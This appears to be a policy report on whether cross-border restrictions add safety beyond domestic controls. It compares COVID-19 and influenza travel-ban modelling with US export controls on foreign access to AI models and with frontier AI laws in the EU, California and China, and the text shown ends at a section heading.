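# Do cross-border restrictions add safety once domestic controls are in place? Travel-restriction evidence and limits on access to AI models

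## The question, and the two kinds of control it compares

Governments have two broad kinds of control against a danger that can cross borders. A domestic control limits risk inside one jurisdiction, such as isolating sick people during an epidemic, or safety testing and misuse filters for an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A cross-border restriction limits movement or access between jurisdictions, such as a travel ban, or a licence requirement for foreign users of a model. Many governments used both during the COVID-19 pandemic. In June 2026 the United States briefly barred foreigners from two models made by the American company Anthropic. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, this was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

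When both kinds of measure apply at once, it is hard to tell how much each one contributes to safety. The question is therefore how much a cross-border restriction reduces risk beyond what domestic controls already achieve.

Some invented numbers show why the wording matters. Suppose a country expects 1,000 infections over a winter if it does nothing, 700 if it only bans travel, 200 if it only isolates the sick, and 180 if it does both. The ban prevents 300 infections compared with doing nothing, but only 20 compared with isolation alone. A health minister who already runs an isolation programme and is deciding whether to add a travel ban needs the second figure. In other cases, a ban may prevent more infections alongside isolation than on its own, for example if isolation teams can handle only so many cases a week and the ban keeps the number below that limit.

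The same reasoning applies to an AI company that offers a model over the internet with filters that refuse most requests for help breaking into computer networks. Suppose the government then bars foreign customers. Foreign criminals whose requests the filters already refused lose no dangerous capability. The ban adds safety only by cutting off those who had found a way around the filters and have no substitute, meaning no other model or supplier that gives them the same dangerous capability.

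### Terms from epidemiology

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects under current conditions. An outbreak grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. At an R of 2, a hundred cases lead to two hundred in the next round of infection and four hundred in the round after. At 0.8, they lead to eighty and then sixty-four. Even if the virus stays the same, R falls when people stay at home, wear masks or become immune. Most domestic controls work by lowering R.

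An imported case is an infection that someone caught elsewhere and carried into the place under study. Local transmission is infection between people within that place. A travel ban forbids some or all journeys between places, which reduces imported cases but does little directly to reduce local transmission.

Quarantine separates people who may have caught a disease but have no symptoms yet, usually for about as long as symptoms take to appear. (Isolation separates people who are known or suspected to have the disease.) Quarantine can be either kind of control. It is a domestic control when a health authority quarantines the neighbours of a local patient, and a cross-border restriction when it quarantines everyone who gets off a plane, even though they stay in a hotel inside the country. A restriction can also postpone an outcome without preventing it, and the delay is the length of that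 postponement.

### Terms from AI policy

A trained AI model consists of model weights. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on the most advanced models, defines a weight as a number that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers and customers send requests over the internet, so the provider can filter those requests and cut off users. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, after which the developer can no longer control the model's use. Compute is the computing power, mainly from specialised chips, that developers need to train and run models.

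An export control is a rule that requires government permission before certain goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or foreign people. In the United States the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, administers most of the controls that matter for AI. Instead of writing a general rule, the bureau can send an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular exporter that a particular product now needs a licence. HSF Kramer describes the bureau's growing use of these letters. The bureau has sent them to the chip designer Nvidia about sales to China.

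In export law, the border can also depend on a person's nationality rather than their location. The June 2026 order covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", as quoted in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, a newsletter by Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations. It therefore applied to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco but not to an American in Toronto. Travel bans have often exempted citizens too, but people can carry a virus whatever their nationality, so a rule based on nationality is less suited to controlling the spread of a disease than to restricting possible attackers by who they are.

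### Which domestic AI controls exist, and which of them bind

Asking what a border measure adds "once domestic controls are in place" assumes that they are in place. As of December 2026 this is partly true, and the extent varies a good deal by country.

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2025, they have had to notify the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and to assess and mitigate its systemic risks (roughly, large-scale harm to public safety or society). The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can request information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines run up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever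 is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission's AI Office has said that it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and to keep the formal powers for cases where those fail.

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out a way to meet the Act's duties, which still apply to companies that don't sign it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Four of those five are American, so this domestic control already applies to foreign models when they enter the European market. If a provider keeps one version of a model for all its customers, people outside Europe may also get some of the protection.

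California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is also binding, though it mostly requires disclosure. It covers "frontier models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They can be fined up to $1 million for a breach, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

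The company sets the thresholds in its framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting developers to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) says there is no substantive safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as also built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

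One clause of SB 53 contains a rough version of the added-effect question. The law does not count a risk as catastrophic if it comes from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This excludes risks from information already available in a library or through a search engine, but not from information available only from a rival company's model. Rival models are the more important substitute when assessing cross-border restrictions.

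The main federal control is voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed by President Trump on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to design a scheme for reviewing models before release. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the developer and the government jointly choose which partners get early access. The review concerns hacking, and the order sets up no comparable test for help with biological weapons. It states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

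As of August 2026 the scheme was close to final, and companies went to Washington on 4 August to review the draft. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. The capability threshold is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check which models the government has examined, or how strictly.

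HSF Kramer doubts that the scheme is voluntary in practice, because a developer that stays out risks sudden export controls. This reading of the incentives is plausible, although the one developer that faced such controls in June had given the government an early look at its model. The episode shows more clearly that the federal government's legal powers are uneven. It has a binding tool for foreign access but, apart from ordinary criminal law, only a voluntary one for domestic release. Froman argues that without legislation it can regulate AI companies only through "ad hoc legal contortions", including export controls. An American cross-border restriction may therefore look valuable because it substitutes for a missing domestic rule, which might work better. A binding federal law is still only a proposal. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER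 Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced one such bill in July.

China has binding rules on AI, but Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a news report of 4 November, confirmed that it had no unified national AI law and that the state planning agency intended to speed up work on one. The main rules for chatbots and similar services are the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Providers must stop illegal content and act against users who break the law, and services capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, write that a generative AI product needs two filings, one with the central internet regulator and one with its provincial office. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in effect since 1 January 2026, added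 a general clause on monitoring AI risk, which DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* treats as possible groundwork for further rules.

The Chinese measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not cover services that a Chinese company offers only to foreigners, or research that never reaches the public. They also include a cross-border restriction on foreign services entering China. If a foreign service does not comply, the internet regulator can have other authorities take "technical measures" against it. Much of the text concerns political content, discrimination and privacy rather than cyberattacks or weapons.

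Developers also have their own safeguards, such as testing before release, filters on requests, and limits on who may use the strongest models. Companies adopted these voluntarily, as the California legislature noted in SB 53, adding that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient. The law made these commitments somewhat more binding, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework now faces a penalty. It can still change the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. SB 53 counts making a model available for copying as deployment, so a large developer must report on the risks before it publishes a model's weights. But the developer's filters work only on models it hosts, so they don't cover downloaded copies.

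### What a cross-border restriction might be for

A government that limits foreign access to AI may have any of four aims, and official texts tend not to separate them. For example, one sentence in the June executive order refers to enhancing "both our national security and our global AI dominance".

One aim of a border restriction is to protect the restricting country from attacks launched from abroad with its own technology. There is an obvious reason to expect it to add protection beyond domestic controls, since a domestic prosecutor can charge a hacker in Ohio far more easily than one in a country that does not extradite. Another aim is to protect other countries from what the restricting country exports. The pandemic counterpart is an exit ban, such as the one Chinese authorities placed around Wuhan in January 2020, which could prevent infections elsewhere whether or not it helped Wuhan.

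A third aim is to slow a rival. The Regulatory Review's *The United States Regulates Artificial Intelligence with Export Controls* (2025) cites an analyst who describes the 2024 American chip rule as an attempt to keep advanced AI chips from China and limit its ability to obtain or make alternatives. Countries do not normally restrict travel to hold back a competitor.

The fourth aim is to gain time, which helps only if someone uses it. During an epidemic, hospitals can add beds and laboratories can develop tests. With AI, defenders can find and repair software flaws before attackers get a tool that exploits them. But the June order's early-access scheme for trusted partners is also meant to give defenders a head start, regardless of borders. A cross-border restriction should get credit only for the time it adds to that head start.

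This report judges restrictions only by their safety aims: protection at home, protection abroad, and time that is used for defence. It leaves out the aim of slowing a rival, which concerns relative power and could succeed without making anyone safer. Slowing a careless rival may improve safety, but that benefit should then appear as fewer attacks or accidents, which can be counted under one of the other aims.

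This report compares travel bans with limits on AI access by drawing on two separate literatures, one on epidemiology and the other on AI policy and export control. The comparison does not rest on earlier work that makes it. Froman instead likens American control over advanced models to China's hold on magnets and Iran's on the Strait of Hormuz. That analogy captures the bargaining power of whoever controls a chokepoint, but it offers no method for estimating how much danger a closure removes. Epidemiologists have tried to measure this for travel restrictions.

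## What epidemic theory predicts about closing a border

In simple epidemic models, the effect of closing a border depends mostly on whether R in the receiving country is above or below 1. If R is above 1, a partial closure delays the local epidemic but barely changes its size. If R is below 1, a closure prevents infections for as long as it lasts, but it prevents fewer as domestic controls improve.

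### When R is above 1

Suppose that an outbreak abroad grows exponentially at a rate r per day, and that a constant share of the infected people there travel. The number of infected arrivals then also grows at rate r. If the receiving country blocks a share c of them, the remaining 1 − c still get in, and growth abroad gradually makes up for the missing ones. In D days arrivals multiply by e^(rD), so they catch up with the level they would have had without the restriction when

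e^(rD) × (1 − c) = 1, which gives D = ln(1/(1 − c))/r,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the disease spreads equally fast in both countries, the local epidemic follows the same curve as before, D days later.

If an outbreak doubles every three days, blocking half of the imported cases delays the epidemic in the destination country by three days, blocking 90% delays it by about 10 days, and blocking 99% delays it by about 20. Going from 90% to 99% means stopping nine out of ten of the infected travellers who still get through, and it adds only about ten days. The delay is longer if the disease spreads more slowly. If measures in both countries stretch the doubling time to 12 days, blocking 90% delays the epidemic by about 40 days. Domestic controls that slow an epidemic without stopping it therefore make a border closure more useful for gaining time.

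In *A simple explanation for the low impact of border control*, Scalia Tomba and Wallinga (2008) argued that border measures have a weak effect because they remove a proportion of imported infections while the number of infections abroad keeps multiplying.

The formula can be checked against the 2009 influenza pandemic. Air traffic to and from Mexico, where the outbreak began, fell by about 40%. Bajardi, Poletto and colleagues (2011), in *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread of 2009 H1N1*, fitted a worldwide model to the dates on which countries found their first cases. They estimated that the fall in traffic delayed the virus's arrival in other countries by less than three days on average. Their estimates of R and the length of infection imply a growth rate of about 0.18 per day. At that rate, the formula gives a delay of 2.8 days for a 40% cut in traffic.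 In their simulations, a 90% cut delayed arrival by about two weeks.

Simulations in *The Waiting Time for Inter-Country Spread of Pandemic Influenza* produced the same pattern. With a reproduction number (R) of 1.5 and 400 travellers a day leaving the source country, the median delay before the disease spread to the other country was 57 days. The median rose to 66 days with 100 travellers a day and to 83 days with 10. R had a larger effect than the number of travellers. With an R of 3.5 and 400 travellers a day, the median delay was 17 days.

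In the formula, c is the share of infections that a measure stops from reaching the community, which may be much smaller than the share of travellers it affects. *Introduced cases, spread of infection in a community and travel control measures* (Arino, Djuikem and Hurford, 2026) describes a model in which tests before departure had almost no effect on the size of the epidemic at the destination. Even a perfect test for infectiousness missed travellers who had caught the disease too recently to be infectious. Quarantine on arrival catches them, but in the model it helped substantially only if it began early and removed more than about 80% of their transmission.

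### Late bans, early bans and luck

The formula assumes that the restriction applies from the start, but governments usually act after they notice an outbreak, when some infections have already crossed the border. Borgs, Huang and Zhao (2025), in *Travel Bans vs. Other Disease Mitigation Measures*, modelled this case with two large communities linked by infrequent travel. An outbreak starts in one community, and a total travel ban begins once a small fixed fraction of that community has been infected. The paper proves that, as the communities become very large, the ban changes neither the probability of a large outbreak in the second community nor its final size. Local measures that begin at the same moment and push R below 1 keep infections in the second community to a vanishing fraction of its population, even with travel open.

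Their simulations had 10 million people in each community and an R of about 3. Their scaling formula gives an expected total of very roughly 30 infections carried into the second community by the time 1% of the first had been infected. After that, the second community could sustain its own epidemic, and the ban delayed the peak only slightly.

This is strong evidence against late bans, but 1% of 10 million people is 100,000 infections, and a government with good intelligence might act before then. Borgs and colleagues reply that true infections usually far exceed detected ones and grow quickly. The theorem also assumes that local measures are strong enough to bring R below 1. In a country where they aren't, they are a less attractive alternative to a ban.

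Arino and colleagues looked at earlier bans, with an R of 1.5 in both places. Without restrictions, the epidemic infected an average of 49.4% of the receiving community. A complete ban within the first few days of spread abroad cut that average by more than 98%. A ban triggered by the first case detected at home began on day 73 on average and cut infections by 73%. When the ban began only after 11 cases at home, the reduction fell below 20%. Waiting for 60 detected cases abroad worked better than acting on the first case at home, because infected travellers arrive before anyone detects them.

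Chance explains these large reductions, which seem to conflict with the claim that closing a border only delays an epidemic when R is above 1. An R of 1.5 is an average, and many infected people infect nobody. In a standard model in which people transmit and recover at constant rates, the chain of infections from one imported case dies out by chance with probability 1/R, or two-thirds at an R of 1.5. One imported case would therefore start an epidemic with a probability of about 33%, and ten independent cases with a probability of about 98%. A nearly complete ban can prevent an epidemic if it holds until the outbreak abroad is over. A leaky ban against a growing outbreak only delays the epidemic, because it lets in, say, one case this week and ten a few weeks later.

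Travel limits can also do more than delay an epidemic when they apply across many regions. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2020) define a region-to-region reproductive number, the average number of other regions to which one infected region passes the virus. If it is below 1, the disease eventually disappears everywhere. The number is proportional to the travel rate and grows exponentially with how long regions take to impose local controls. For example, if each infected region would otherwise infect three others, cutting travel by 75% lowers the number to 0.75. Faster local action also lowers it, so the two measures together can bring it below 1 when neither would alone.

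Bajardi and colleagues calculate a similar threshold for the global air network and reach a more pessimistic result. They find that containment requires a very low R or an extreme reduction in travel. A few airports connect to a great many others, which keeps the number of newly infected places per infected place far above 1 even after large traffic cuts. The results differ partly because Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam assume that regions suppress their own outbreaks, and the sooner a region does so, the fewer infections it exports.

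### When R is below 1

Below 1, each imported case starts a chain of infections that shrinks and ends. The imported person infects R others on average, those people infect R² in total, and so on. Counting the imported case itself, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

To see why, call the sum S. Multiplying every term by R gives the same series without its first term, so R × S = S − 1 and S = 1/(1 − R). Each imported case therefore leads to a total of five cases, including itself, when R is 0.8, and two when R is 0.5.

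Suppose ten infected people arrive each day and R stays constant long enough for daily cases to level off. A restriction that blocks 90% of these arrivals has the following effect.

| R | Total cases per imported case | Daily cases, 10 imports a day | Daily cases, 1 import a day | Daily cases the restriction removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 50 | 5 | 45 |
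| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 200 | 20 | 180 |

The restriction always prevents 90% of the cases that stem from imports, but the number prevented depends heavily on domestic control. If better case isolation lowers R from 0.8 to 0.5, the same restriction prevents 18 cases a day instead of 45.

These totals include the travellers, who are ill whether or not they cross the border. If we exclude them, the restriction prevents 36 local infections a day at an R of 0.8 and nine at an R of 0.5. Some of the travellers will also infect people in the country they could not leave. Arino and colleagues find that travel limits slightly enlarge the epidemic in the source country for this reason, so a restriction benefits the world less than it benefits the country that imposes it.

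The benefit of closing a border is largest when R is just below 1, but daily cases then take a long time to settle. At an R of 0.95, they take about 45 rounds of infection to reach 90% of their settled level. With five days per round, that is more than seven months, and R rarely stays constant for that long, so the figures for R near 1 need to be treated with caution. At an R of 0.8, daily cases take about ten rounds, or seven weeks, to reach the same point.

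In a country with no local cases, every future infection must begin with an imported one. If life there has returned to normal and R would be well above 1 once the virus got in, border control is the main protection against an epidemic. This fits with a finding the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) reported from simulations of the COVID-19 pandemic, that restrictions worked best in countries with few or no existing cases.

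### How border cases change the domestic measures a country needs

So far we have treated R as fixed. In practice, governments tighten domestic measures when infections rise and relax them when infections fall. Imported cases may then lead to extra weeks of domestic restrictions but little change in the number of infections.

Vattiato, Lustig and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling Aotearoa New Zealand's COVID-19 protection framework*, give a simple model of this. A government tolerates i* new community infections a day. When infections are below that level it uses mild measures, which leave R at R1, above 1. When infections are above it, strict measures bring R down to R2, below 1. If b infected people enter the community from abroad each day, the share of time p that the country must spend under strict measures is

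p = (R1 − 1 + b/i*)/(R1 − R2).

For infections to stay near i*, the time-averaged R times i*, plus the b new arrivals, must equal i*. Solving for p gives the formula.

If the reproduction number R is 1.2 under looser measures (R1) and 0.6 under strict ones (R2), a country with no border cases spends a third of its time under strict measures. That share rises to half when border cases equal 10% of the tolerated level of infections, and to 100% when they equal 40%. Above 40%, even permanent strict measures cannot hold infections at the tolerated level. Vattiato and colleagues treat 40% as a practical upper limit because R mostly stayed above 0.6 in high-income countries with ongoing epidemics during 2021, even while cases were falling.

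The effect of infected arrivals depends on the size of b relative to i*. Five infected arrivals a day add about 17 percentage points to the share of time spent under strict measures if the government tolerates 50 infections a day, but less than one point if it tolerates 1,000. The effect is also larger when domestic measures are weaker. If strict measures lower R only to 0.8, the same five arrivals add 25 points in the country that tolerates 50.

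The study's full simulation of the Delta variant, which included age groups, vaccination and contact tracing, gave a similar result. It compared 5,000 infected arrivals a year with 20,000. If emergency measures were imposed once daily reported cases passed 50, the extra arrivals raised the time spent under those measures from 15% of the year to 39%, and infections over the year from 32,000 to 46,000. With a threshold of 1,200 cases, emergency measures took up 5% of the year at both levels of arrivals, and infections rose only from 553,000 to 554,000.

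A study that compares only infections can therefore miss much of what a border restriction does. New Zealand's policy resembled the strict one, under which imported cases have large effects. It kept community infections at zero or very low levels for most of the pandemic's first 18 months. Most other countries tolerated far more infection, so the same number of imported cases would have made less difference to them.

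### What the simple results assume

The results above assume that people mix uniformly, that R does not change as cases rise, and that nobody alters their behaviour. Relaxing these assumptions can raise or lower the estimated value of a border restriction.

Travellers may infect more or fewer people than residents do. Creswell, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneity in the onwards transmission risk between local and imported cases*, note that arrivals may isolate quickly or face extra testing, while business travellers may meet more people than usual. If an imported case infects ε times as many people as a local case, it leads to 1 + εR/(1 − R) cases in total. At an R of 0.8, the total is two cases if quarantine cuts a traveller's transmission to a quarter of the local level, and nine if the traveller infects twice as many people as a resident does. A travel ban therefore prevents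 far fewer cases where arrivals already go through effective quarantine.

An average R can also hide groups in which the disease spreads faster. A country with an average R of 0.8 may still contain a crowded workplace or an unvaccinated town where R is above 1. An imported case that reaches such a place can start a large local outbreak that the 1/(1 − R) formula does not predict. But uneven mixing does not always change the conclusion. Borgs and colleagues repeated their simulations on more realistic contact networks, including one fitted to phone data from Copenhagen, and late travel bans still did little.

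R may depend on the number of cases. In Vattiato and colleagues' simulation, contact tracers find 70% of the people infected by a known case while detected cases stay below 100 a day, and none above that level. Suppose that R is 0.8 when tracing works and 1.2 when it does not. Ten imported cases a day lead to 50 daily cases, which the tracers can handle. Twenty-five lead to 125, so tracing fails and an epidemic follows. Blocking half of those 25 keeps daily cases near 63 and prevents the epidemic. This is the most important exception to the rule that partial restrictions achieve little, and it applies only to a country close to the limit of its domestic system's capacity.

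Imported cases can also change R by bringing in a new variant. Vattiato and colleagues warn that their finding of a negligible border effect during widespread transmission does not cover this possibility.

Changes in people's behaviour can lower or raise R. People who see cases rising tend to avoid contact even without a government order, which slows the epidemic, so a closure could avert less harm than a model with a fixed R implies. But success at the border can also weaken domestic control. Arino and colleagues note that people in places without cases become less worried and less willing to accept local restrictions. Relaxing those restrictions does no harm while the closure keeps infections out, and it is a real benefit of closing the border. But R may then be well above 1 when an infected traveller gets through.

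### When a delay is worth having

On its own, delaying an epidemic by ten days changes neither the number of people who fall ill nor the height of the peak. The benefit depends on whether the country can use the delay to finish useful preparations, such as training contact tracers or vaccinating the people most at risk. Bajardi and colleagues judged that in 2009 a two-week delay would have given countries time to improve surveillance and allocate resources, but far too little to develop and distribute a vaccine.

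Waiting for a vaccine therefore requires measures that can hold infections down for many months. Plank, Sushames and colleagues (2025), in *Joint economic and epidemiological modelling of alternative pandemic response strategies*, compared the cost of doing this with that of letting a slowed epidemic run its course. Under their elimination strategy, a country keeps strict border controls and uses domestic restrictions only to end occasional outbreaks. Under suppression, it holds R at 1 through continuous domestic restrictions. The costs of both strategies grow every day, while the cost of a slowed epidemic levels off once the epidemic ends. Holding infections down is therefore cheaper only if an effective vaccine or treatment arrives before a threshold date, which is later for more severe diseases.

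Whether border controls or continuous domestic restrictions cost less depends on how easily the disease spreads without any controls. In a model that uses costs estimated from New Zealand's experience, suppression through continuous domestic restrictions costs about NZ$21 per person per day when each case would otherwise infect three others. Elimination through border controls costs about NZ$11.50, including the restrictions needed to end outbreaks. When each case would infect only 1.5 others, suppression costs about NZ$4.30 and elimination about NZ$7.50. Border control is therefore cheaper against a highly contagious disease, at least for an island country that can keep most infections out. Elimination would cost more if imported cases caused outbreaks more often or if outbreaks took longer to detect.

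In the model, the vaccine's arrival date is known and the vaccine works completely, but a real government has to guess at both. If the vaccine comes late, or a more contagious variant gets past the border first, the country may face the full epidemic with almost no immunity after paying for months of border controls.

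## Simulations of travel restrictions within China and between countries

To estimate the effect of a travel restriction during the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers fit an epidemic model to data on cases and journeys. They then rerun the model with only the restriction removed. If both runs include the same domestic measures, the difference between their results is the restriction's added effect.

Many early studies examined the ban on travel out of Wuhan, the Chinese city where the pandemic began. Authorities closed the city on 23 January 2020, just before Lunar New Year, and extended the restrictions to all of Hubei province by 26 January. In *The effect of travel restrictions on the geographical spread of COVID-19*, Quilty, Diamond and colleagues (2020) used phone location data to estimate that an average of 345,000 people left Wuhan each day in the 23 days before the ban and 25,300 in the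 23 days after it, a fall of 93%.

### Effects on other Chinese cities

*The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus* (Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues, 2020) uses a model that divides the world into more than 3,200 areas around major transport hubs. People move between the areas daily, at rates taken from airline records, ground-travel statistics and, within China, phone location data. The researchers fitted R to the infections that other countries had found in travellers from China, and got an average R of 2.57, with infections doubling every 4.2 days.

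With transmission otherwise unchanged, the Wuhan travel ban delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by about three days. By 31 January it had reduced infections outside Wuhan by about 10%, though the reduction in particular places ranged from 1% to 58%. The ban came too late to do more because, in the model, about 7,500 people outside Wuhan had already caught the virus by 22 January, enough to sustain epidemics without further arrivals.

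Quilty and colleagues directly estimated how much the travel ban added to the effect of domestic measures. They simulated outbreaks in Beijing, Chongqing, Hangzhou and Shenzhen that began with infected travellers from Wuhan. From 23 January, R in these cities either stayed at 2.2, representing no domestic measures, or fell to 1.1 or 0.55. The researchers ran each scenario with and without the ban.

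The ban made no substantial difference at any of the three values of R. It cut infected arrivals from Wuhan to below one a day within two days, but by then each city probably had a thousand or more local infections. Beijing, for example, had received about 465 infected travellers, who had led to about 4,000 local infections (95% range 1,400 to 25,000).

However, the main comparison stops on 1 February, nine days after the ban began, which is a short time to see an effect when R is low. Infected arrivals in Beijing had peaked at 37 a day. If they had continued at that rate with R at 0.55, the 1/(1 − R) formula implies that Beijing would have settled at about 80 cases a day instead of approaching zero. That is probably too high, because domestic measures in Wuhan were also reducing the number of infected travellers. Still, the ban may have mattered more once domestic measures had brought the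 first outbreaks under control. Quilty and colleagues leave open whether travel restrictions work better at preventing the virus from returning after a government relaxes its other measures.

The results were also more mixed for cities with fewer than 7 million people, where infected travellers arrived later. The ban may have delayed or prevented some outbreaks there. But the model includes only direct journeys from Wuhan, and travellers from nearby large cities would probably have brought the virus to many smaller places.

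An earlier ban might have achieved more, but the government had little basis for one. Quilty and colleagues estimate that lasting local transmission in the four cities began between 1 and 8 January. Scientists identified the cause of the disease as a new coronavirus only on 8 January, and had not yet confirmed that it spread between people. *Effect of Travel Restrictions of Wuhan City Against COVID-19* estimated that a three-day delay in the ban would have raised the risk that Wuhan exported to other provinces by about 40%, and a week's delay by about 65%.

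A study by Lai and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2020, compared travel bans between cities with two kinds of domestic control: finding and isolating cases early, with the help of contact tracing, and reducing contact through measures such as school closures and bans on gatherings. According to Johns Hopkins' appraisal of the study, *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, the model covered 340 cities and used phone data to estimate both travel between them and contact within them. It estimated the effect of isolation from the shrinking delay between patients falling ill and their cases being confirmed. The researchers then simulated the epidemic with different combinations of measures.

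Early detection and isolation prevented the most cases of any single measure, and contact reduction had an effect of similar size. Travel bans between cities had the smallest effect, because the virus had already spread beyond Hubei. Combining all three prevented the most cases. Without any of them, China would have had 67 times as many cases by 29 February, according to China Daily's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions reduced COVID-19 cases in China, experts say* (2020). That figure is for all three measures combined, so it is not evidence for the travel bans alone. Introducing the measures a week later would have tripled the number of new infections.

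The model probably overstates the benefit of isolation, because it assumes that people infect nobody once health workers detect them. Its results also imply that China detected more than half of all infections, whereas Chinazzi and colleagues estimated about a quarter. If the lower figure is right, isolation reached fewer infected people, and contact reduction, which also limits spread from undetected cases, accounted for more of the reduction in spread. Travel bans would probably still rank low, because more undetected infections outside Wuhan would mean that the ban came even later in the epidemic.

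At least one study reached a quite different result. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of population movement on the spread of 2019-nCoV in China*, estimated that without the Wuhan ban there would have been 118% more cases over the following week. They found a close correlation between the number of people arriving from Wuhan and confirmed cases in other cities. Quilty and colleagues suggest that early testing programmes focused on people who had recently been in badly affected areas and missed people infected locally. Models based on confirmed cases may therefore give travel too much weight, and this could partly explain the disagreement.

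### Effects on cases exported from China

The Wuhan ban helped other countries more than it helped Chinese cities such as Beijing and Chongqing, which had received far more infected travellers. Using daily case reports from mainland China and data on its international flight connections, Wells, Sah and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Impact of international travel and border control measures on the global spread* that 230 infected people had left mainland China by 15 February. They estimated that 779 would have left if Wuhan and the rest of Hubei had stayed open.

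The closures reduced daily exported cases by 81%, but they reduced the total by only 71% because roughly 100 infected people had already left. Counting from 23 January, exported cases passed 50 on 28 January instead of 25 January. The totals with and without the closures are both based on the epidemic that China reported, which already included any effect of its domestic measures. The difference between them is therefore the effect that the closures added to those measures. Wells and colleagues measured this effect in exported cases and did not simulate the epidemics that those cases started.

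In the model, screening passengers for symptoms at airports caught 82 cases by 15 February, far fewer than the 549 that the closures kept from leaving. About 64% of infected travellers had no symptoms yet when they landed. That share falls to about half if sick people keep travelling until they need hospital care.

Chinazzi and colleagues found a similar initial effect. In their model, the Wuhan travel ban reduced cases exported from mainland China by 77% in early February, within the 70–80% range that *Effectiveness of international border control measures during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports from a review of early studies. But exported cases began to grow again after two to three weeks as the epidemic spread in other Chinese cities. Before the ban, about 86% of exported cases came from Wuhan. Afterwards, Shanghai was the largest source, with 28%, followed by Beijing and Shenzhen.

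The value of this reduction depended on how many infected travellers a country would otherwise have received. Quilty and colleagues assume an R of 2.2 and that about 10% of infected people cause 80% of transmission. Under these assumptions, most imported cases infect nobody, and each has about a 12% chance of starting a lasting epidemic. If a country would have received ten infected travellers, a 71% reduction leaves it with about three, and its risk of an epidemic falls from about 73% to about a third. A country that would have received 100 still receives 29, and its risk is still about 98%.

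This may be why the estimated delays were longest in regions with fewer travellers from China. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* cites an unpublished model in which international restrictions on travel from China delayed the arrival of infected people by 11 days in Africa and nine in South America. The protection weakened once other countries had large outbreaks. By the second half of February these countries included Italy, South Korea and Iran, and restrictions on travel from China did not cover arrivals from them.

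Chinazzi and colleagues also simulated the limits on travel to and from mainland China that airlines and several governments introduced in early February. They could not calculate exactly how much traffic the limits had stopped, so they compared reductions of 40% and 90%, each with three levels of transmission. The table gives the number of infected people arriving in other countries from mainland China each day by 1 March.

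| Transmission | 40% less travel | 90% less travel |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 170 | 35 |
| 25% lower | 26 | 5 |
| 50% lower | Below 10 | Below 10 |

Reducing transmission by a quarter and travel by 40% led to fewer exported cases than reducing travel alone by 90%. With transmission unchanged, the 90% reduction delayed the epidemic in mainland China by no more than two weeks. It also kept exported cases down only briefly, because at the fitted doubling time, 35 cases a day become 170 in about ten days.

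Chinazzi and colleagues describe the two measures as having a "synergistic effect". This is true of the delay, as the formula in the previous section predicts. In their simulations, cutting transmission by a quarter moved the peak in mainland China from late April or early May to late June. But the stricter travel limit kept fewer cases out of other countries when China controlled its epidemic better at home. Cutting travel by 90% instead of 40% removed about four-fifths of exported cases in both scenarios, which was 135 cases a day with transmission unchanged but only 21 with transmission a quarter lower.

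### Imported cases compared with local infections

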